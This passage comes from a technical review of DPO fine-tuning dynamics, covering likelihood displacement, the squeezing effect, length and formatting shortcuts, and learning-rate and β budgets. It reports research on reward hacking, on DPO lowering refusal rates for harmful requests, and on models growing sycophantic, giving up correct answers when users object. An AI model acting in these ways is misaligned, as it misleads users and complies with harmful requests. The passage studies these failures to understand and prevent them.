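The last row is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the other rows, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. Models trained without the first fine-tuning stage gave similar results, and so did training with IPO.

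This happens because of how a network chooses its next token. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the hidden vector (multiply matching entries and add the results). Training the network to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points in that direction.

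In an invented example, "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one. Each token has a two-number vector whose first number represents agreement: "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1). For each unit the hidden vector moves in this direction, the logit of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" falls by 3 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 85%, 5% and 10%, one unit of movement takes "No" to 53% and "Yes" to 46%, and a second takes them to 13% and 87%. At a β of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60 to 0.51 over the same two steps. "Yes" gains because "Never" is a stronger refusal than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards agreement.

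For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors. If S⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

and a higher score predicts a larger fall. They tested this by training on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity, taken from two standard preference datasets. On the first, UltraFeedback, the score ranked the sets perfectly by how far the preferred answers fell. Training on the least similar pairs made the preferred answers more probable. Counting how many edits separate the two texts, a more obvious measure of similarity, predicted nothing useful. Displacement is therefore not an inevitable result of DPO, and how much of it occurs depends heavily on the pairs.

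Razin and colleagues also used DPO to train models to refuse harmful requests. Each model generated two answers to each request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. DPO made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most requests before training, so for over 70% of prompts the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals, much like "No" and "Never". When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, the refusal rate rose.

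Fisch and colleagues prove a related result for a much simpler bag-of-words model, in which each word has the same probability wherever it appears. The probability of a text therefore depends only on how often each word occurs. If all words start out equally probable, each DPO step on a pair of equally long texts lowers an upper bound on the probability of the preferred text. Probability shifts to texts that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected one.

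Take a vocabulary of four words (the, cat, dog, sat) and the preference "the cat sat" over "the dog sat". The only difference is cat against dog, so training raises the logit of "cat" and lowers that of "dog":

| Margin Δ | Loss at β = 0.1 | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |
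| 6 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 0.0005% | 75% |

The probability of the preferred sentence rises at first and then drops well below its starting value, while the loss improves throughout. Real language models take word order into account and would not fail so crudely, but they can also lower the loss by exaggerating whatever differs between the two answers.

### The effect of pushing down the rejected answer

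In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) focus on the part of the DPO update that makes rejected answers less likely. When training lowers the probability of an answer that is already unlikely, most other answers lose probability too, and it shifts to the answer that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely.

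When training pushes down a single token k, it raises the logit of every other token j in proportion to π(j), so the most probable token gets the largest boost. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and training pushes down the last with a step of size 1. The new probabilities are about 71%, 21%, 7% and 1%. The rejected token lost less than 4 percentage points, but the leading token gained 11, mostly from the two tokens that nobody had rejected.

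When the preceding text is the same in both answers, the upward push on the preferred token exactly cancels this side effect. Once the answers diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the rejected answer's tokens receive only the downward push. Shared weights can then spread the effect to other answers.

In DPO, the factor σ(−βΔ) weakens this push as the margin Δ grows, but only slowly when β is small. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 20, the rejected answer has become almost 500 million times less probable relative to the preferred one, yet the factor has only dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, likewise attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that keep producing large gradients after their loss has become small.

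Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain the same imbalance differently. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. The gradient for the rejected answer is then π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) times as large as the gradient for the preferred one, and it grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. This overstates the problem, because training adjusts the model's weights, not the probabilities directly. The gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size, at β · σ(−βΔ). An asymmetry remains, though, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so a token at 1% responds about 99 times as strongly as one at 99%.

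Experiments by Yan and colleagues support the overall pattern. In a toy network with four prompts and ten possible answers, the preferred answers at first became more probable, then less probable as probability spread to two answers that appeared in no preference pair. The run lasted 2,000 epochs, far longer than any normal DPO run. They describe the toy network as an amplified version of what happens in language models.

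They also trained Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese-English model, to solve mathematical problems, and GPT-4 marked the solutions. Before DPO, the model earned full marks on 32.2% of problems. DPO raised this to 37.1% when the model had written both answers in each pair, but lowered it to 26.8% when both came from elsewhere. The probability of the rejected answers fell most slowly when the model had written both, as the theory predicts for the best result. The 33-billion-parameter version improved in both cases, from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own answers and to 46.6% with answers from elsewhere.

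Using the model's own answers does not guarantee safety, because the refusal pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment also came from the model. The results probably differed because of how similar the two answers in each pair were. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 select the best and worst of eight solutions and dropped problems where all eight were equally good or bad, whereas most of the refusal pairs consisted of two refusals.

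### Is a falling likelihood always a bad sign?

Rafailov and colleagues reply that some fall in the log-probability of preferred answers should be expected. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on these answers before DPO, so the answers look much like samples from that model. Over such samples, the average of log(π/π₀) is minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained model, which is the reverse of the direction used in the usual penalty. This average starts at zero and cannot rise above zero. For example, if the reference model gives two answers 50% each and training changes this to 90% and 10%, the average falls to −0.51, even if the 90% answer is better.

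They checked this against the win rates from their summarisation experiments. As the probability of preferred answers in held-out data fell, the win rate first rose and then, past a certain point, declined. The curve looked much like the one for ordinary KL divergence. The win rate was therefore still improving when likelihood began to fall, so stopping a run at the first sign of that fall would have been too early. This argument does not cover the refusal experiment, where the lost probability went to responses that complied with harmful requests. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction-following, given how well DPO has worked there.

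Pushing down rejected answers may be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO update into its upward and downward parts. The downward part had no clear effect of its own on answers like those in the training data, but later in training it shaped the model's behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. If so, weakening the downward push would have a drawback as well as a benefit.

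A falling likelihood therefore says little until someone looks at which answers have gained, and the usual training curves cover only the labelled ones.

### What grows with training time

Under-determination comes from the data and does not increase during training. A second epoch repeats the same comparisons, so it adds no information about unseen answers, but the extra steps give the model more opportunity to drift in directions that the data do not constrain.

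Margins, by contrast, keep growing for as long as training continues on consistent labels. For a single pair under plain gradient descent, if each unit of change in the weights has a constant effect on the margin, z = βΔ follows

z + e^z = 1 + kt

where t is training time and k is a constant that includes the learning rate. Early growth is roughly proportional to time, but later growth is only logarithmic. Raising z from 3 to 4 takes 13 times as long as raising it from 0 to 1. AdamW can undo much of this natural slowdown, because its steps stay about as large when all the gradients shrink gradually together. The learning-rate schedule and the number of steps then matter more than the flattening loss curve would suggest. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a way to curb this kind of overfitting, though they prefer to change the loss.

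Likelihood displacement also accumulates, but it can begin at different times. In the "No over Never" example, the probability of the preferred token falls from the first step, whereas the probability of "the cat sat" rises before it falls. A lower learning rate only moves the model less far along the same path in a given number of steps. The effect remains because Razin and colleagues derive it for infinitely small steps.

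Stopping early has a similar limitation. Fisch and colleagues show that, in their bag-of-words model, the preferred text deteriorates faster the more it resembles the rejected text. Stopping early enough to protect the most similar pairs leaves the model undertrained on the more distinct ones.

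## Which shortcuts does the model pick up from the preference data?

Preferred and rejected answers usually differ in more ways than quality. The preferred ones may be more accurate, but they may also be longer, contain more lists or come from a different model. The model can lower the DPO loss by learning any difference that helps predict which answer was preferred, even one that had nothing to do with the labeller's choice.

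### How an incidental feature widens the margin

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse this with a simplified model in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, apart from a normalising constant. They divide the features into core ones, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which merely accompany it. The implicit-reward margin then has two parts:

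βΔ = β(a · C + b · S)

C and S are the differences in core and spurious features, respectively, between the preferred and the rejected answer, and a and b are the changes in the model's weights on those features from the reference model. The loss depends only on the sum a · C + b · S, so a large b · S lowers it just as much as an equally large a · C.

At the first training step every pair has the same influence, so each feature's weight changes in proportion to the average difference in that feature between the preferred and rejected answers. In an invented dataset, only the preferred answer is correct in 40% of pairs and only the rejected one in 20%, an average difference of 0.2. Only the preferred answer has a bulleted list in 50% of pairs and only the rejected one in 10%, an average difference of 0.4. The first step therefore raises the weight on lists twice as much as the weight on correctness.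 A lower learning rate makes both increases smaller but doesn't change their ratio.

A spurious feature that does not differ on average between chosen and rejected responses can still gain weight if its differences correlate with those of a core feature. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. In the simplified model, it starts only after the core weight has moved. More data of the same kind removes neither leakage nor the effect of an average difference, because both come from how the pairs were produced rather than from having too few of them.

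A cheap way of making preference data shows how strong these features can be. In delta learning, a larger model writes every preferred answer and a smaller one from the same family writes every rejected answer, so nobody has to judge them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature then predicts the label. If a share p of the larger model's answers has the feature, and a share q of the smaller model's answers, guessing from that feature alone has an accuracy of

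½ + ½|p − q|

With shares of 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. A feature can also predict the label poorly overall but well within one subject, for instance if the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one in mathematics but fewer in programming.

Curci and colleagues measured length in several datasets built from the same prompts:

| Models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers | Preferred answer is longer | Median difference, in characters |
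|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by an AI judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 48% | 0 |

Length does not predict which OLMo 2 answer is preferred, but formatting still can. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only features such as bold text and hash signs ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair of models.

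They then trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for 1,000 steps. Implicit-reward accuracy was about 27% higher on the data from a single pair of models than on the judged data, yet benchmark scores were worse. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on average from the judged data and lost 0.1 from the single-pair data. This is only indirect evidence for shortcuts, because labels that always follow model size are also more consistent and so easier to learn. But having nine models write the answers, still without a judge, raised the average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B. Mistral 7B did not benefit, and all the gains stayed well below those from the judged data.

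### Length

Researchers have studied length more than any other shortcut. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Labellers only slightly favoured longer answers. In the dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, and a lower β made them longer still.

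In a two-epoch run on the dialogues with a β of 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first 10% of the first epoch. The win rate also peaked in that period, and afterwards only length and KL divergence kept rising. GPT-4 was the judge, and it tends to favour longer answers, so some of the early improvement may have been due only to length. Park and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO often appears to converge within a few hundred steps. If they are right, a checkpoint chosen for its win rate may already have learned the shortcut.

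Length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward on answers that the trained models wrote themselves. On the preference pairs, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, so measurements on those pairs would not have revealed the problem.

The DPO loss may be part of the reason models learn to write longer answers. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.05, the total rises by 5 for a 100-token answer and by 10 for a 200-token answer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes DPO sensitive to length itself, and the paper's modified loss shortened answers by 10% to 40%.

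Preference data can also teach a model to write shorter answers. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used DPO to make a model sound more colloquial, and the preferred answer was the shorter one in 68% of pairs. One run cut the median answer length from 237 characters to 75. Answers still shrank when the two answers in each pair differed in length by no more than 30 characters, because colloquial writing tends to be brief.

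In their 2024 scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues tested which models rely most on length. For each model size and checkpoint, they collected the model's answers to held-out prompts and fitted

log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = γ · length of y + error

They then compared R², the share of the variance that length explains. It was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, and at every size it was higher when the KL budget was smaller. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference model, relies more on simple features.

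Keeping the model close to its reference with a tight KL budget is only a partial defence against reward hacking. It limits the total effect, since Park and colleagues got shorter answers with a higher β, but length then accounts for a larger share of what the model has learned. Neither study varied the learning rate, so we don't know whether a budget set through the learning rate has the same effect.

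### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues' remedy is to add a term to the implicit-reward margin inside the loss:

βΔ + α(length of y⁺ − length of y⁻)

This α is unrelated to the earlier ones. With an α of 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 0.5 instead of zero, and the factor that sets the pair's influence drops from 0.5 to 0.38. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.62. In the two-epoch dialogue run, the corrected model's answers grew little and its win rate improved throughout. It finished with a higher win rate than the ordinary model and less than 40% of that model's KL divergence.

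The same length correction did not stop over-optimisation when Rafailov and colleagues applied it to Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries, so the model was evidently exploiting more than length. The curve of win rate against KL divergence shifted, but win rate still rose and then fell as divergence increased. At low KL divergences, the corrected model had lower win rates than the ordinary one, and they suspect that the correction may even make over-optimisation worse.

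*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this is a general pattern, in which correcting one bias redirects the optimisation towards others. Measuring the improvement is also difficult. AlpacaEval, a common chat benchmark, has a win rate designed to discount length, but telling one model to write longer or shorter answers still moved that score between 23% and 29%.

### Rare answers with misleading labels

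The shortcuts described so far come from patterns across many pairs, but a single pair can also mislead the model if it is the only evidence about some kind of answer. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. In Type I reward hacking, a bad answer that rarely appears in the data happens to win its comparison, and the model gives it too much probability. In Type II, a good answer that rarely appears happens to lose, and training makes a model that already favoured it worse.

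They use a prompt with three possible answers to prove that both can happen. One answer has a true reward of 1 and, in the versions shown here, the other two have a reward of 0. Each answer has a logit that training can set anywhere from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the N comparisons are between answers 1 and 2, and one is between answers 1 and 3. In that one, the lower-reward answer wins, which happens 27% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model when the rewards differ by 1. They assume, in DPO's favour, that it already has the correct logits for answers 1 and 2.

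| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average true reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type I: answer 1 is the good one** | | | | | |
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Best possible model | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Model after DPO | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| **Type II: answer 3 is the good one** | | | | | |
| Reference model, already the best possible | 21% | 21% | 58% | 0.58 | 0 |
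| Model after DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.12 |

In both cases DPO moves the third logit as far as it can go, because only one comparison involves that answer, so no other comparison opposes the move. This happens at every β and however many times the data compare the other two answers. In the Type I case, the DPO-trained model is closer to the reference model than the best possible model is, so a small KL divergence does not rule out reward hacking.

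IPO fails in the same Type I example. Language models are less prone to this failure because what they learn from similar answers can outweigh one bad label. That helps little when an answer is unlike anything else in the data.

### Traits that no single pair shows

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut that cannot be seen in individual preference pairs. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, from asking whether the model was sure to claiming that an expert disagreed. OLMo 3 7B abandoned its answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

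The preference data contained no obvious cause. Only 4% of the 260,000 pairs were conversations with several turns. In 11 of these the user corrected a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. An AI judge found that preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user's views about equally often. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 11% of the time.

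The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. Nearly half the preference pairs came from delta learning, with Qwen3 32B writing the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. On the same test, the larger model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in more than a third of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models they trained on answers from different pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

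DPO's loss may explain this. If a large model writes all the preferred answers and a small model writes all the rejected ones, the implicit reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's. Training therefore moves the trained model in the direction from the small model to the large one, which can change its behaviour in situations the prompts never cover. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the rate only to 21%, whereas six other losses that contrast preferred and rejected answers, including IPO, raised it at least as much as DPO did.

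The label swap also made the model less accurate overall, from 56% to 39% on the full set of questions. The increase after DPO also depends on the kind of challenge. When the user named a specific wrong option, OLMo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO.

Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked to the behaviour, but this barely changed its rate, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Other datasets can give different results. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), DPO on 25,000 pairs that a selection method picked from the 740,000 in the Tulu 2.5 dataset made several models more sycophantic than DPO on a random subset did. The same method made a difference of less than 3 percentage points, or none, on the delta learning pairs.

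### How soon each shortcut takes hold

Limits on training can only prevent the model from learning shortcuts it has not already picked up. In Park and colleagues' dialogue run, most of the growth in length came in the first tenth of an epoch, so stopping after one epoch instead of two, or even after a quarter of one, would not have prevented it. A lower learning rate would have delayed this growth, but in the simplified model of core and spurious features, it delays useful learning just as much.

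An early shortcut can also hold back later learning. Once length or style has widened a pair's margin, that pair has less influence on later training steps. Pairs that contradict the shortcut gain influence and can correct it, but they can be rare. In the Gemma 2 data above, at most 13% of pairs contradict the rule that longer is better.

Leakage builds up later, so short training is more likely to contain it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) therefore relies on a limited training budget to keep leakage small, and cancels the average difference in style with extra pairs whose labels favour the opposite style.

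Sycophancy also increased gradually with more training data. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on random subsets of the delta learning data, and the model gave in 14% of the time with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000. But its ability to tell preferred from rejected answers improved along a similar curve, so training on less data would also have reduced the intended learning.

Short training should help most against rare misleading labels. In Rashidinejad and Tian's equations for plain gradient descent, the gap between two answers' logits changes at a rate proportional to how often the pair appears in the data. A pair that makes up one in 10,000 comparisons would therefore need a very long run to have its full effect. AdamW rescales the steps, which may weaken this protection.

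## How does the learning rate limit how far the model moves?

A model moves away from its reference one step at a time, and the learning rate scales every step. The learning-rate budget, S, is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A run of 2,000 steps at a constant rate of 10⁻⁶ has a budget of 0.002, and so does a run of 1,000 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁶. With the usual warm-up and decay, S is roughly half the peak rate times the number of steps.

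How far the model moves on a given budget depends on β, the optimiser and the model itself. For plain gradient descent, Kruzhilov derives an approximate equation that connects them.

### The margin equation

For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss given earlier is −βσ(−βΔ), the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, times the gradient of Δ. Let g be the length of Δ's gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which measures how sensitive the margin is to the weights. One step of plain gradient descent moves the weights a distance of η · βσ(−βΔ) · g in the direction in which the margin rises fastest. Each unit of distance in that direction adds g to the margin, so in one step

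growth in Δ ≈ η · β · σ(−βΔ) · g²

Multiplying both sides by β turns Δ into the implicit-reward margin, u = βΔ. Since 1/σ(−u) equals 1 + e^u, the result rearranges to

(1 + e^u) · growth in u ≈ β²g²η

Adding this up over the whole run, with g held constant, gives

u + e^u = 1 + β²g²S

This is the equation behind the slowing growth of margins described earlier, with its constant filled in. Some solutions are:

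| β²g²S | u = βΔ | Probability given to the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 51% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 |

In this model, the learning rate and the number of steps matter only through their effect on S, so they are interchangeable. A lower rate moves the weights along the same path more slowly, but a long enough run gets just as far. When S is large, each further tenfold increase in S adds about 2.3 to u.

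Lowering the learning rate shrinks the margin by a smaller proportion in runs that would otherwise separate their pairs widely. Halving the rate halves the margin if it cuts β²g²S from 0.1 to 0.05, but reduces the margin by only 16% if it cuts β²g²S from 100 to 50.

The learning rate and the number of steps are not perfectly interchangeable, because batches vary randomly. The random parts of the steps partly cancel, so their total grows with η times the square root of the number of steps. Halving the rate and doubling the steps leaves S unchanged but shrinks this random drift by about 30%.

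The equation's weak point is that it treats g as a constant. Kruzhilov estimated g from the logged gradients of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a LoRA adapter, and it rose from about 250 at the start of training to 360 to 370 by the end of the first epoch. Since the equation contains g², that growth alone roughly doubles the effect of each step. The equation also considers one pair in isolation, but in a real batch every pair's gradient changes the margins of the others. Kruzhilov uses it only to estimate orders of magnitude.

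### Why a smaller β can mean less movement

Lowering β lets the model move further only when β is large enough, because β also multiplies the gradient. For large β, the margin equation gives a margin of about log(β²g²S)/β, so a smaller β means more movement. This fits the usual reading of β as the strength of the tie to the reference model. When β is very small, the margin is about βg²S/2, so halving β halves the movement. Setting the derivative of the margin, u/β, with respect to β to zero shows that movement peaks at exactly u = 2, where β²g²S is about 8.4.

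Kruzhilov measured this rise and fall by training the 4B model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, at 14 values of β. Every run used plain gradient descent with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a schedule of 9,078 steps, or six epochs, which makes S about 0.91. The table compares some of the measurements with the values the margin equation gives for g = 250. Kruzhilov took the measurements on held-out prompts and pairs, at each run's checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. That loss was computed with β = 1 for every run to make them comparable.

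| β | KL divergence per token | Mean margin Δ, measured | Margin Δ from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 68 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 162 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 151 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 77 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 28 |

The equation predicts the shape and height of the peak roughly correctly, but places the peak at a β of about 0.012, which is about four times too high. Some mismatch is unsurprising, since g does not stay constant and the measured margins are averages over many held-out pairs.

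Kruzhilov explains the shape with a stopping tolerance, τ. On this account, training on a pair effectively ends once the slope βσ(−βΔ) falls below τ, because noise and the decaying learning rate then swamp what is left of the signal. The slope starts at β/2, so with a β below 2τ training never gets going, a region that Kruzhilov calls the dead zone. Above it, the margin at which training stops is

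Δ = log(β/τ − 1)/β

which peaks at a β of about 4.6τ and then declines. Matching the peak to the measurements gives a τ of about 0.0006 and a dead zone below about 0.0012.

The tolerance may not be the whole explanation. At a β of 0.0025 the formula allows a margin of 429, almost three times the measured average. The margin equation also produces a peak without any tolerance, because the run is finite. Whichever explanation is right, an intermediate β moves this model furthest at a fixed learning rate with plain gradient descent.

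The conventional β of 0.1 lies well to the right of the peak, where the usual reading of β is correct. These divergences are per token, so they are not comparable with the figures from the RLHF experiments, which are for whole answers. At 0.54 per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of about 108.

### Equal losses at different distances

Because the loss sees only the product βΔ, a run with half the β can have the same loss with twice the margin. Kruzhilov produced such pairs of runs by halving β and doubling the learning rate. On UltraFeedback, with the same 4B model and plain gradient descent, the results after six epochs (averaged over four random seeds) were:

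| β | Peak learning rate | Held-out DPO loss | KL divergence per token | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.521 | 0.81 | 48.6% |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.522 | 0.28 | 62.4% |

The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judging the answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. The model that had moved three times as far had a win rate 14 percentage points lower, but its held-out loss did not show this. Both β and the learning rate differ between the runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate. It also lacks the starting model's win rate, so we can't tell whether either run had passed its best point.

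Similar pairs of runs with other models or datasets differed in KL divergence by factors of about 2 to 10. Their held-out losses sometimes matched less closely, differing by up to 0.03 on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, where both models moved very far from the reference.

### What AdamW changes

The margin equation does not apply to AdamW and its relatives, which nearly all practical DPO runs use. In AdamW's step, η · m/(√v + ε), multiplying every gradient by β multiplies both m and √v by β, so the factor nearly cancels. The small constant ε keeps the cancellation from being exact, but β affects the step size only when the gradients are tiny. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, ε halves the step at a β of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for the Qwen model on UltraFeedback and about 10⁻⁵ for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model. Both are thousands of times smaller than the usual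 values of β.

With AdamW, the left-hand side of the hump mostly falls outside the range of β used in practice. The first steps are about equally large at any ordinary β, and a smaller β then lets the margin grow further before σ(−βΔ) begins to shrink. A lower β therefore means more movement, which is the usual view. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, the Qwen model stayed close to its reference at β values of 10⁻⁶ and below but learned clearly at 0.001.

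AdamW moves a weight with a steady gradient by about the learning rate, η, at each step. Over the whole run, such a weight moves by about S, the learning-rate budget, which is the sum of η over all steps. With a peak rate of 10⁻⁶, an average rate of half that, and 2,000 steps, S is 0.001, so a weight of 0.02 could change by about 5%. Most weights move less because their gradients keep changing sign.

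A small limit on each weight is still a loose limit on the model, because billions of weights can shift together. If every entry of the gradient held steady, the margin for a pair would grow in each step by about

η × (sum of the absolute values of the entries in Δ's gradient)

Neither β nor σ(−βΔ) appears here, so in this idealised case the margin grows in proportion to S throughout, without the slowdown seen in plain gradient descent. Real runs fall between these two cases. As the signal shared across batches fades, differences between batches make up more of the gradient, and m shrinks relative to √v.

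A learning rate means little unless we know the optimiser. Kruzhilov trained with plain gradient descent at learning rates hundreds of times those usual with AdamW, and the 4B model still barely moved at some values of β.

### Answer quality across five model sizes

The best direct evidence on learning rates comes from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* by Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on example answers, then ran DPO on each for one epoch using Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference data behind OLMo 3. With about 259,000 pairs in batches of 128, a run took about 2,030 steps. They used AdamW with no weight decay and a learning rate schedule with 10% warm-up and linear decay.

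The search covered the same nine settings for every model size, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. It was then widened where the results looked promising, to between 10 and 18 settings per size. Each model was scored on four chat benchmarks, where another language model judges the answers, and on seven benchmarks with fixed criteria, such as school mathematics, multiple-choice science and following formatting instructions.

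For the 4B model, the best and worst of a block of 16 settings produced models about 295 points apart on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings as in chess. With that gap, the better model wins about 84.5% of comparisons. The best setting raised the model's rating by 176 points, which gave it a 73% win rate against the starting model. The worst setting therefore left the model about 120 points below where it started, and the starting model would win about two thirds of comparisons with it.

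The best settings depended on the size of the model and on the kind of benchmark. Each entry below gives the learning rate and then β, and an asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the range tested for that size:

| Model | All eleven benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Fixed-criteria benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶*, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶*, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶*, 0.01 |
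| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷*, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷*, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶*, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶*, 0.02 |

For models of 4B parameters and above, chat quality was best at learning rates a tenth or less of those that suited the two smaller models. One possible reason is that training updates more weights at once in a larger model, so the same rate changes its answers more, but the experiment does not test this. Many of the best settings lie at an edge of the grid, and 0.01 was the lowest β tested, so the results show which direction is better more than where the optimum lies. At 14B, where Mahadik and colleagues also tried 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁸, the best rate was not the lowest one.

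Llama models gave similar results. On chat benchmarks, the best learning rate fell from 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 1B to 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 3B and 10⁻⁶ at 8B, though the 8B model comes from a different release.

At 4B, 8B and 14B, the best learning rates for the fixed-criteria benchmarks were 5 to 10 times as high as the best rates for chat. A developer who chose the learning rate by mathematics and multiple-choice scores would therefore have given up some chat quality. The ranking of settings also differed widely between fixed-criteria benchmarks, which their average does not show. Mahadik and colleagues compared the rankings from individual benchmarks using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.47 to 0.84 between pairs of chat benchmarks, depending on model size, but only −0.10 to 0.27 between pairs of fixed-criteria benchmarks.

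### Settings do not carry over

Mahadik and colleagues found that reusing a small model's tuned settings for a larger model often failed, although it would save a lot of computing. They tested the nine shared settings and measured regret, which is 0 for the best of the nine on the new model and 1 for the worst.

Across all eleven benchmarks, the best of the nine settings at both 0.6B and 1.7B was a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with a β of 0.01. At 4B, this setting was nearly the worst of the nine, with a regret of 0.997. Halving the learning rate and keeping the same β gave the best result at that size.

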